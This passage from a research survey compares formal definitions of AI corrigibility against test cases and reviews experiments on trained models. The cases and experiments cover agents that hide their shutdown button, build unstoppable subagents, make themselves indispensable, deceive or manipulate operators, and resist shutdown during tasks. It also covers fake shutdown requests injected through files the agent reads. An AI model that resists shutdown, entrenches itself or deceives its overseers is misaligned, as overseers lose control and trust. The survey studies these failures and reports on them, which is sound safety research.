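Working with preferences has a practical advantage, because an analyst can test whether an agent satisfies POST without knowing how its environment works. But the arguments that an agent with such preferences will behave safely rely on causal assumptions that a diagram would make explicit.

Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent's options affect its prospects only by changing the chance of a press. In a causal diagram, the only path from the decision to later outcomes would run through the button. The assumption would fail if preventing a press meant cutting off all communication with people, because that would also change the agent's prospects without a press. The sixth assumption does not cover this case, because it concerns the agent's attitude to tampering and not the side effects of tampering.

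In Example 26, the two kinds of operator differ only in the equation that determines the operator's report. Both report accurately when they aren't manipulated, so no amount of data from unmanipulated operators could distinguish them. To tell them apart, an agent needs an experiment or a prior belief about what manipulation does. Nayebi's switch-access utility raises a different causal problem. It compares the agent's beliefs before and after the agent acts, so the agent could lose utility for discovering that someone else had broken the switch.

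Neutrality depends on the same distinction between conditioning and intervening that caused problems for utility indifference. In the earlier example, an agent will earn 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and it can build an arm to press its own shutdown button after tails. Suppose shutdown comes before any payment, and there is already a small chance of shutdown independent of the coin.

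| | Expected payment given early shutdown | Expected payment given late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the toss | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 0 | 10 |

If shutdown comes late, an agent that built the arm can be sure the coin landed heads. Building the arm is therefore better given late shutdown and no worse given early shutdown, so a neutral agent reliably builds it and causes its own shutdown half the time. Thornley expects that seeking shutdown will nearly always require the agent to give something up, which would normally stop it from building the arm. But under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the agent would give up as much as 2.5 for the arm, because the two rows differ by 2 × 2.5 = 5.

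Thornley says that agents that satisfy Neutrality+ act as if they were certain they could not affect the chance of shutdown at each moment. In this example, such an agent still treats the time of shutdown as evidence about the coin. A causal version of Neutrality could instead value each option under an intervention that fixed the trajectory's length. The arm would then be worth no more than watching, but the agent would plan for situations in which it kept running even though someone had pressed the button. Taylor's objections to causal indifference would apply to neutral agents too.

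## Test cases for corrigibility: where the definitions agree and disagree

Shutdown instructability, non-obstruction and shutdown alignment are conditions on a policy, and an analyst who knows the policy, the human and the environment can check them. Utility indifference and causal indifference specify what an agent should maximise, and the resulting policy meets those conditions only in favourable circumstances. POST with neutrality restricts an agent's preferences, and deference from uncertainty results from giving an agent the human's utility as its goal.

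Each case below tests whether the three conditions allow a behaviour, and whether an agent of the kind described by the other definitions would behave that way. Most of the answers are original derivations with invented numbers. The tables at the end mark the answers that come from a source.

### Subagents without an off switch

Suppose an agent builds a helper that nobody can switch off. In Carey and Everitt's model, an agent has shut down only if its subagents have too, so this agent would disobey a shutdown request. It therefore fails both shutdown instructability and non-obstruction. Shutdown alignment only requires the system to stop when stopping would leave the human better off, so it allows the helper if stopping would never do so.

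A utility-indifferent agent builds the helper if doing so improves its task performance at all, but a causally indifferent agent does not, because it counts the penalty for failing to stop. Whether a neutral agent builds the helper depends on whose lifetime determines the length of a trajectory. Suppose the agent makes 1 paperclip if shutdown is early and 3 if it is late. If it builds the helper, it makes 1 fewer paperclip itself, but the helper makes 5 more after the agent has stopped.

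| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| No helper | 1 | 3 |
| Helper, if the trajectory ends when the agent stops | 5 | 7 |
| Helper, if the trajectory ends when both have stopped | 0 | 2 |

On the first way of counting, building the helper is better at both lengths, so a neutral agent reliably builds it. On the second, the extra 5 paperclips belong to a longer trajectory. Building the helper then only reduces the total at any given length by one paperclip, so the agent does not build it.

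An agent that defers because it is uncertain has a reason to keep the helper stoppable. In the earlier off-switch game, acting at once was worth 0.2 and waiting for a reliable human was worth 0.6, so the agent would give up as much as 0.4 to preserve her chance to decide. But the agent must be uncertain about the goal itself, not just about how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. It might want to learn whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

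### A broken button

Suppose the wire from the shutdown button snapped before the agent arrived, and the agent could mend it at a small loss of utility. If H represents the human's request, the request no longer leads to shutdown, so an obedient agent has to mend the wire. The third informal criterion is less strict, because Soares and colleagues would accept an agent that at least notified the programmers of the break.

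If H instead records the signal that reaches the agent, the intervention do(H = 0) bypasses the broken wire, so the agent shuts down and counts as obedient. The fault then matters only for vigilance, and only if the human ever needs to stop the agent; otherwise the human counts as vigilant despite the fault.

Causal indifference also depends on whether H is the request or the signal. The agent mends the wire to avoid the penalty for not stopping if H is the request, but gains nothing by mending it if H is the signal. The mechanisms in Taylor's version move the button itself, so her agent would mend a wire behind the button but would not unlock a cover that kept people from reaching the button.

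Carey and Everitt point out that utility indifference gives the agent no reason to maintain equipment that only matters during shutdown. A neutral agent also leaves the wire broken, because mending it lowers utility at every trajectory length and otherwise only changes the chance of each length. For the same reason, it would not give up utility to break a working button. In the off-switch game, an agent that defers to the human because it is uncertain would give up as much as 0.4 − e in utility to repair the wire, where e is the chance that the human makes the wrong decision.

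### A foreseen side effect

In Thornley's example, an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button. Suppose the agent knows that this will bury the button but does not care. In Ward and colleagues' sense, the agent does not intend to bury the button, since it would build there just as readily if the button were certain to survive. A definition of corrigibility that forbade only *attempts* to prevent shutdown would therefore allow the factory.

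Shutdown instructability and non-obstruction exclude the factory, because obedience does not depend on motives. The fourth informal criterion also excludes it, because it requires the agent to preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down. A utility-indifferent agent would build there as readily as Thornley's neutral agent would. If H is the human's request, a causally indifferent agent chooses another site.

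An honest act can also resemble manipulation. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that takes extra care to make a new subagent corrigible, which helps convince its programmers that the agent itself is corrigible. This care takes effort and makes the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button, as bribing or deceiving them might. An indifferent or neutral agent would not take this care to reassure anyone. Removing an agent's reason to influence the shutdown request therefore also removes a reason to earn trust honestly.

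### Withholding information

In the earlier example, the AI system's project is worth −1 to its user one time in ten and 1 otherwise. If the system sends no reports instead of false ones, the user still expects to gain 0.8 by letting it continue, so the system is still shutdown instructable if it would stop on request.

It is also non-obstructive. If the user's values change so that a harmful project is worth −100 to her, she expects 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 from letting the project continue, so a vigilant user asks the system to stop and gets 0. Non-obstruction requires only that she do as well as she would under shutdown, and she does, although a truthful system would have let her average 0.9.

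Shutdown alignment does no better, because it requires the agent to stop without being asked only when stopping looks better given what the *human* observes. A system that knows the project is harmful can carry on and still count as aligned if the human's observations don't reveal the harm.

Indifferent and neutral agents will not give up any utility to inform the human. An agent that aims to maximise her utility would speak up or stop a harmful project itself. However, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* warns that the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what the human wants, so an agent that avoids shutdown to maximise those payoffs can still be a concern.

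### Becoming indispensable

Suppose an AI system manages a hospital's records. If it keeps the old records system as a backup, its work is worth 1 and stopping it is worth 0. If it deletes the backup to free resources, its work is worth 2, but stopping it is worth −3.

Deleting the backup violates caution, so the system is not shutdown instructable. It can still be non-obstructive and shutdown aligned, because letting it continue is better than stopping it. The indifference methods do not prevent the deletion if it helps with the task. In Carey and Everitt's versions, the utility function for shutdown penalises only a failure to stop. A neutral agent also deletes the backup if doing so is advantageous at every trajectory length.

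An agent that shares the hospital's utility weighs the gain from deleting the backup against the chance q of needing to stop. Deletion is worth 2(1 − q) − 3q and keeping the backup is worth 1 − q, so the agent deletes the backup if q is below one quarter. Its uncertainty about needing to stop protects the hospital only if q is above that threshold.

Caution does not distinguish entrenchment from usefulness. A good system would also fail the condition if the staff had simply come to rely on it over many years and losing it would now leave them worse off than the neutral level. Whether it should fail depends on whether control means being able to stop a system at all or being able to stop it without falling below that level.

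### Always shutting down

An agent that always shuts down immediately is obedient and never gives the human a reason to ask it to stop. If stopping does no harm, the agent satisfies all three conditions. None of the recipes would normally produce it, because they all reward the agent for doing its task. The four informal criteria allow it, but Soares and colleagues also list formal requirements that exclude it, including the ban on incentives to cause shutdown.

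Researchers disagree about whether causing shutdown is a fault. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats both blocking and causing shutdown as failures. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage such requests. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, goes further and defends agents that seek their own shutdown. If such an agent learned to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm, which would also alert people to its dangerous capabilities.

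Gunter and colleagues think an agent that shuts down as soon as it can is fairly safe but not very useful. Soares and colleagues raise the greater worry of a shutdown-seeking agent that cannot reach its own button and manipulates people into pressing it. Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious. Shutdown instructability only partly protects against it, because it excludes an agent that does enough real damage to violate its caution condition but allows one that gets itself switched off with an empty threat.

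### Manipulation that makes the human more watchful

Suppose an agent invents a story about another system going wrong so that its operator will check the agent's work more closely. Carey and Everitt accept that shutdown instructability allows this if the agent does enough good to compensate. Non-obstruction and shutdown alignment also allow it, but the second informal criterion forbids it.

An agent that shares the operator's utility can have a reason to tell the story. In the off-switch game, waiting for an operator who is wrong 30% of the time is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Suppose the story reduces her errors to 10% but distresses her, which lowers utility by 0.1. Waiting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the agent deceives her for her benefit. An indifferent or neutral agent would tell the story only if it also helped with the agent's task.

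### Does correctability rule out deception?

The four informal criteria rule out deceiving the programmers only because one of them forbids it. The formal conditions do not rule it out. Suppose a research agent does work worth 5 to its operator and lies about why it needs more computing power, which lowers her utility by 1. She still gains 4 by letting it continue, so the agent can still be shutdown instructable despite the lie. By the causal definition, it has deceived her into granting the request.

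The converse also fails, because an agent can be completely honest and still refuse to stop. The table uses the earlier example of a project that is harmful one time in ten. The system reports on the project, earns a reward for continuing, and either honours or ignores requests to stop. The user asks it to stop only if it reports harm.

| Report | After a request | User's expected utility | Shutdown instructable? | Shutdown aligned? | Deceives her by the causal definition? |
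|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Stops | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honest | Continues | 0.8 | No | No | No |
| Always "safe" | Stops | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the project is harmful |
| Always "safe" | Continues | 0.8 | No | Yes | No |

The system in the second row tells the user that the project is harmful and that it will not stop, then carries on. She has no false beliefs, but she can't control the system. The system in the third row would obey any request to stop, but it lies to her so that she never makes one. Both systems leave her with 0.8, but only the third-row system is shutdown instructable.

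The last row is odder, because a refusing system becomes shutdown aligned by lying. Once it lies, the user no longer observes anything that would make stopping look better. The lie is not deception under the causal definition, because nothing she does can stop the system, so it gains nothing by lying and does not intentionally cause her decision. Sobel's definition would count the lie as deception when the project is harmful.

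Gunter and colleagues argue that an AI that does not resist shutdown will not deceive people to avoid it, and so will not hide its intentions until it has gained enough power to act on them. This follows if "not resisting" rules out every way of avoiding shutdown. But their formal definition allows temporary resistance, so an agent could deceive people for a while and still meet it.

Causal indifference provides a more reliable link. Its objective fixes the request by intervention, so the agent gains nothing by talking the human out of it. The agent therefore does not intentionally cause her to withhold the request, and so cannot deceive her into doing so under the causal definition. Carey and Everitt report that indifference methods in general remove the incentive or intention to influence the request, but this does not hold for utility indifference. In the coin example, the agent gained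 by arranging for its button to be pressed after tails. If it could not build an arm to press the button, it could tell its programmers an alarming lie so that they would press it.

Even a causally indifferent agent can have a motive to deceive people in order to influence their other decisions. Taylor's agent, for example, might deceive its programmers to keep them from using bombs after the button failed. Nayebi treats deference and truthfulness as separate utilities, which fits the fact that neither implies the other in general. He adds that truthfulness supports the ban on causing shutdown, because a truthful agent cannot give people false reasons to press the button.

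Obedience can also be part of a deception. Soares and colleagues mention what Nick Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*, in which an agent pursues its programmers' intended goal only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. If an analyst treats each moment as a separate shutdown problem, this agent can be obedient at every moment before the turn.

### Control in logics of ability and belief

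Logics of strategic ability offer another way to describe control. In Marc Pauly's *Coalition Logic*, ⟨C⟩φ means that a group of agents C has a joint action that guarantees φ whatever everyone else does. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, adds an operator for the opposite:

> Iab_C φ ↔ ¬⟨C⟩φ

This reads "C is unable to ensure φ". The operator is defined from ability, so it adds nothing the logic could not already express, but it makes the rules for inability easier to state. Wang motivates it partly by AI safety, where people often want to know what a system cannot do as well as what it is disposed not to do.

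The logic applies directly to shutdown, although Wang does not analyse that case. Let h be the human and s the statement that the AI system has shut down. If ⟨h⟩s is true, the human can guarantee shutdown, so the system cannot guarantee that it keeps running. The converse does not hold. Suppose the system chooses one of two servers to run on while the human chooses one to disconnect, and neither sees the other's choice. Then the system cannot guarantee that it keeps running, and the human cannot guarantee shutdown either. Wang proves the general point with the game of matching pennies, which has the same structure.

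The logic is also useful for subagents. If a group cannot ensure something, no smaller part of it can. But Wang shows that agents that are powerless individually may succeed together. For example, a system might survive only if one copy sends its data and another accepts it, which testing each copy alone would miss.

Other cases show the difference between ability and control:

- **The indispensable agent:** let w mean that the human is no worse off than neutral. She can ensure s but not s ∧ w, so the logic can express her predicament.
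- **The obedient agent:** a chatbot that always stops on request may still be *able* to open a new window and carry on. The logic records that ability, but not the fact that the chatbot never uses it.
- **The reversed agent:** suppose the analyst removes every action that the chatbot's policy never takes. ⟨h⟩s is then true if the chatbot obeys, but also if it does the opposite of what the user asks, because she can stop it by asking it to continue. The formula does not say which action brings about shutdown.
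- **The secretive agent:** a user who has never heard of the stop command can still ensure shutdown in this logic, because it represents no one's knowledge.

Wang acknowledges that the logic covers a single step and does not distinguish inability from ignorance of one's abilities. Other logicians have added knowledge and time to logics of ability, and Wang proposes doing the same for inability.

Epistemic logic can express some of what is missing. None of the epistemic logics in the earlier sections defines corrigibility, and neither does Wang's logic. But a rough definition for the project example is possible. If d means that the project is harmful and r means that the human asks the system to stop, we could require:

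> (B_a d → B_h d) ∧ (B_h d → r) ∧ (r → s)

In words, if the system believes the project is harmful, the human believes it too; if she believes it, she asks the system to stop; and if she asks, the system shuts down. The system therefore stops whenever it believes the project is harmful. The first clause excludes the obedient liar, which shutdown instructability allows, but it also fails when the human disbelieves an honest warning. The last clause, r → s, is true in classical logic of any system that never receives a request, so it needs an intervention, as in the causal definition of obedience.

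### Why the definitions disagree

Many of the disagreements arise because some definitions concern the agent's reasons and others concern results. Neutrality and the indifference methods remove reasons to interfere with shutdown, so they can miss a case where the shutdown button is buried unintentionally. Obedience tests a result and catches that case, but it misses a system that lies to avoid a shutdown request. Testing for both reasons and results would cover more cases, but it would require knowing more about the agent.

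Other disagreements depend on the human's competence. Deference from uncertainty weakens as the human becomes less reliable, while neutrality is unaffected. Shutdown instructability can rule out a more helpful policy and allow a less helpful one when the human is careless. Suppose the honest, obedient system reports to a user who carelessly ignores one warning in five. She averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.88. Because she sometimes fails to ask when the evidence warrants it, the system does not ensure vigilance and is not shutdown instructable. If it told her nothing, she would average only 0.8, but she would always be vigilant, so the system would meet the condition.

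Requiring vigilance only 98% of the time would admit both the honest system and the silent one in this example. Excluding the silent one would require a standard for what the human ought to know.

The remaining disagreements are about what counts as shutdown and when it matters. Gunter and colleagues let the analyst choose a set of *safe states* that the agent cannot leave. The analyst might count handing control to people for the rest of the run as safe, or exclude shutdowns that leave remote subagents behind, though Gunter and colleagues note that subagents may be hard to count. The analyst could even require shutdown within five minutes of deployment. Thorstad also relates the problem to particular circumstances, and for arguments about existential risk considers only those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. An agent could pass that test while openly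 refusing to stop in all other circumstances, although few people would call it corrigible.

In both tables, H is the human's own request, and an asterisk marks a result that a source states for that case or a similar one. The other entries are original derivations. The first table shows whether each condition allows the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Four informal criteria | Shutdown instructability | Non-obstruction | Shutdown alignment |
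|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a subagent without an off switch | No* | No* | No | Only if stopping is never better |
| Leaves a broken button unrepaired | No, unless it notifies the programmers* | No* | No | Yes, if it stops unasked when it should |
| Withholds what the human needs to judge | Depends on the definition of deception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes itself indispensable | Not covered | No* | Yes* | Yes |
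| Always shuts down | Yes | Yes, if stopping is harmless | Yes | Yes* |
| Disables the button as a side effect | No | No | No | Yes, if it stops unasked when it should |
| Manipulates the human into watching more closely | No* | Yes* | Yes | Yes |

The second table shows whether each kind of agent would behave this way. It assumes that the behaviour slightly helps the agent's task or spares it a small loss, except for always shutting down, which means giving up the task.

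| Behaviour | Utility indifference | Causal indifference | POST with neutrality | Deference from uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a subagent without an off switch | Yes* | No* | Depends on whether the trajectory includes the subagent | Not if it is unsure and the human is reliable |
| Leaves a broken button unrepaired | Yes* | No | Yes | Not if it is unsure and the human is reliable |
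| Withholds what the human needs to judge | Yes* | Yes* | Yes | No |
| Makes itself indispensable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it is unlikely to need stopping |
| Always shuts down | No | No | No | No |
| Disables the button as a side effect | Yes | No | Yes* | Not if it is unsure and the human is reliable |
| Manipulates the human into watching more closely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she gains overall |

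## Applying the definitions to trained models

In the test cases so far, the analyst knows each agent's policy and can work out what it would do in other circumstances. Nobody knows a trained language model's policy in this way. Ward and colleagues argue that their causal definition of intention still suits these models, because an observer can test for intention from behaviour without knowing what the system believes or wants. Experiments on trained models support part of this claim, but the observer has to make substantial assumptions.

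### Inferring intention by fixing an outcome

Under the behavioural definition, an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. Ward and colleagues first apply this to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to collect a coin. The player normally starts at the left end of a level and the coin is at the right end. One agent learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. When the researchers guaranteed the coin by putting it directly in front of this agent, the agent still ran to the end, so by the definition it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when a coin was directly in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

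Both agents run right and reach the coin on ordinary levels, so the intervention reveals a difference that can't be seen in their normal play. But the full definition requires checking every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible. They conclude only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for the first agent's behaviour. As in the example of Alice's donation to charity, an outcome can be one of several reasons without being sufficient.

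They then test GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by changing the user's message and checking whether the meaning of the reply changes.

| GPT-4's original behaviour | What the new message says | GPT-4's new behaviour | Outcome intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help | An ambulance is on its way | Advises chewing aspirin | Yes, getting medical help |
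| Following an instruction to make the user say "banana", hints at a yellow fruit | The user suggests a banana | Stops hinting | Yes, saying "banana" |
| The same | The user suggests an apple | Keeps hinting | No, not saying "apple" |
| Translates French instructions for making an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | Refuses | Apparently, teaching the user to make it |

When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first, then moved on. By the definition, GPT-4 also intended the user to say "monkey". Ward and colleagues offer these exchanges as demonstrations and do not report how often GPT-4 behaves this way.

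The last row is the most informative because its result looks wrong. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text described until the new message named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. If so, it did not intend to teach the user. Or it may have recognised the text all along, and naming the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to teach the user.

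As a control, the tester could name the explosive without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, then the name caused the refusal, and the original test would not be evidence of what GPT-4 intended.

The same problem can affect any test that works through a prompt. In CoinRun, researchers could move the coin and change little else. But a tester can usually only tell a language model that something has changed, and the added sentence may also change how the model interprets the situation or which goal it pursues.

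The link between behavioural intention and an agent's actual reasons also depends on robust optimality. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 approximately meets this condition because it adapts to new prompts across many kinds of task, though they acknowledge that it is unclear how far this holds. They also assume that the observer and the agent share a causal model. The translation example shows that this assumption can fail.

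### What does a language model believe?

The causal definition of deception requires the deceiver not to believe the false proposition, so a tester must also find out what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this is hard. Evaluating methods for detecting strategic deception by an AI system requires examples that are definitely deceptive or definitely honest, and they argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need.

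In one experiment by Smith and colleagues, a system prompt tells Google's model Gemini that it is Qwen, a different model, and Gemini then tells users that it is Qwen. They conclude that the prompt probably changed what Gemini believed rather than causing it to lie. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim without convincing contrary evidence or a prompt resembling a jailbreak, and telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

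Under the behavioural definition of belief, Gemini counts as believing that it is Qwen, because it acts as though it had observed this and can act differently when it gets strong evidence that it isn't. A determined liar would keep making the claim whatever the evidence. Since Gemini believes the claim, it does not deceive its users under the causal definition.

Role-play raises a different problem. In a prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a store of classified documents and has a reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. When they told it that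 it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

MASK would label the reply dishonest. Under the causal definition, whether the reply was deceptive depends on whom the analyst puts in the diagram as the target. The model may have deceived the president, but it did not deceive the person who typed the prompt, who knows the scene is invented and has no false belief. The definition gives a clear answer for each diagram, but the analyst has to decide which diagram describes what the model was doing.

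Asking a model about its earlier beliefs can mislead the tester as well. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model was in the same state each time and could not have made different choices. When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, the models later gave it about 99.9% of the probability.

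If a model's answer to a later question changes, the model therefore need not have changed its mind or lied about its first choice, because it may never have made one. But the second result shows that testers can establish some simple beliefs well enough, at least when the relevant fact is in the prompt.

### Reflex or strategy

Smith and colleagues also want to separate strategic deception from reflexes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a learned reflex. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

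One hard case for the definitions is a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides whether to approve them. Training rewards decisions that favour certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learns to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It could be planning to get around the monitor, or training could have given it a habit of writing harshly about those applicants.

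The behavioural test for intention can help, but it does not show how a model produces its behaviour. A model with enough separate reflexes could respond to each of the tester's interventions as a planner would, and differ only in situations the tester had not tried. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model in many closely related scenarios that change its beliefs, and observing how its actions change.

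### Did misleading someone cause the output?

Shkolnikov applies causal reasoning to experiments on deception. He imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The program trades and denies it a quarter of the time. An experimenter who looked only at the transcripts would find deception, even though the program's denials don't depend on their effect on anyone.

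Language models can produce a similar result because they usually sample their words from a probability distribution. Shkolnikov gave the two models factual records and measured the probability each assigned to a true and a false answer before it replied. When the sampling settings left the false answer possible, about one in five sampled replies was false, including some where the model had assigned the true answer a higher probability.

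He then tested whether the chance to mislead someone affects a model's preferences. In a scenario from earlier research, a trading system called Alpha has acted on a secret tip about a merger, and its manager, Amy, will read its answer about whether it had inside information. Amy already knows about the tip in one version but not in the other, and the payoff is the same in both. When Amy didn't know, the preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen.

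These averages combine positive and negative phrasings of the question. The differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive phrasing, but only 8 points and 1 point with negative phrasing. Shkolnikov concludes that what the recipient knows does influence the models' preferences, but that the size of the effect depends heavily on how the question is phrased.

This experiment resembles Ward and colleagues' test for intention, but their test would guarantee the result a deceiver wants, for instance by ensuring that Amy would think the trade was based on public information whatever Alpha said. Shkolnikov's version guarantees the opposite, that Amy knows about the tip. A model might admit the tip to an informed Amy because she would catch it lying, and still not intend to deceive her when she knew nothing. Running both versions would help to distinguish avoiding being caught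 from intending to deceive.

Shkolnikov also asks where a deceptive strategy comes from. He told the models to protect the trade's gains and warned them that an honest report would forfeit those gains. Also telling them to describe the trade as the result of public analysis had a much larger effect, raising the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. He argues that his experiments cannot show whether any deceptive objective originated in the model, since it could have come from the prompt or the training data.

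Ward and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't depend on where the model's goal came from. GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" even though the goal came from the prompt. A chatbot that competently follows a company's instruction to mislead customers can deceive them under this causal definition. The source of the goal matters more for blame and for predicting what the model will do with a different prompt.

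### Defining deception by its effects

The survey *AI Deception* avoids the problem of intention by defining deception by a signal's effects. Its formal definition requires the receiver's belief to conflict with the signaller's, but not to be false, so it still has the problems that Smith and colleagues describe.

The survey distinguishes deception from ordinary mistakes by three observable signs. A deceptive signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the signaller grows, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver believes and does. The first sign is close to a test of intention because it concerns whether the behaviour depends on what it achieves.

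This criterion is hard to measure. Shkolnikov varied whether concealment would preserve or forfeit Alpha's gains, but the results of his checks that the models had understood these payoffs fell below his standard. In an exploratory comparison, telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would lose money. An experimenter who tested only the profitable case could easily have concluded that the model was lying for profit.

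For some harms, an effects-based definition is enough. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure how often a chatbot flatters its users and adjust its training, without having to determine whether it means to deceive them. They think intention matters more when a system might recognise the test and change its behaviour to defeat the test.

### Do models let people shut them down?

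A tester can measure obedience without ascribing beliefs to the model. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

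An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. When the instruction took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs.

The models may have resisted shutdown because they wanted to keep running or because they were trying to finish the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated the same set-up, as reported in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it saw as its main goal. It stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Thorstad reports that three leading models also stopped resisting when they were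 told that they could shut themselves down by continuing to request the next problem, and when they were told that a more capable system would replace them after they were wiped.

If the models had a strong desire to survive, that last message should have increased their resistance, so the result favours the task-based explanation. It does not rule out a weaker tendency to keep running, which clear instructions override. The clarified prompts also change what the models are supposed to do, so they are not a clean test of intention. A closer test would keep the instructions the same but guarantee that another system would finish the problems. If the models then stopped resisting, they had been resisting to get the problems finished.

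Under Carey and Everitt's definition, a model's reasons don't affect whether it counts as obedient. The experimenters imposed the shutdown whatever the model did, so the experiment tests obedience under intervention, at least in the versions that include an instruction to comply. In the original version, it is less clear that anyone asked the model to stop. A model that fails 2% of the time is still disobedient, because the definition requires it to obey with certainty.

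### Inserting shutdown requests into other tasks

Biyani and colleagues test obedience in many more situations. They take a recorded session of an AI agent working on a software task, insert a request to stop, and record the agent's next response. The agent can stop, postpone shutdown, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. The main experiment covers seven models, six kinds of request and 150 tasks or sessions, with ten insertion points for each, for a total of 63,000 tests.

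Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). Some responses cited a desire to finish the task as the reason. After receiving a warning that the token budget was nearly used up and an order to stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly.

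Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment without signatures, and another in which they hid a fake shutdown request in files that the agent would read. The table gives their results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Ignored genuine requests, signature check available | Ignored genuine requests, no check | Stopped for a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
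| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that cannot check who sent a request can seem disobedient because it is wary of impostors. But this does not explain every failure, since 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. The fake requests also expose a gap in the formal definition of obedience, which covers only what happens when the human asks for shutdown. A model that shuts down for anyone who asks can therefore be perfectly obedient under this definition.

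Inserting a shutdown request into a fixed history is close to the intervention do(H = 0). Logs of real requests would show only whether the model obeys on distribution, as *weak* shutdown instructability requires.

The test measures the decision to obey, D2, not the shutdown, S. Biyani and colleagues block the agent's commands and note that a reply agreeing to stop does not establish a lasting shutdown. The test also does not measure vigilance because, as they acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant.

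No number of tests can establish that a model is certain to obey. Four models never failed on the 50 SWE-chat sessions, but even if those sessions were a random sample, this result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failures in nearly 6% of similar sessions. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Two other language models, acting as judges, scored how much the transcripts looked like an evaluation. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, close to the score of about 0.81 for transcripts from real use, while the other two sets scored 0.95 or more. The SWE-chat tests therefore look fairly natural.

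### Evidence needed for each definition

A tester can observe whether an agent obeys and, as in the gridworld experiments on neutrality, how often it chooses trajectories of different lengths. Most of the other definitions require a causal model or evidence about beliefs.

| Property | What a tester can observe | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience to requests people actually make | Logs of real requests | A way to confirm that the system stopped |
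| Obedience under intervention | Responses to inserted requests | The same, and a good range of situations |
| POST | Repeated choices between trajectory lengths | Evidence that the choices carry over to new situations |
| Behavioural intention | Changes in behaviour when an outcome is fixed | A causal model, to check that nothing else changed |
| Vigilance, caution and non-obstruction | The human's requests and what happens afterwards | A causal model and the human's utility |
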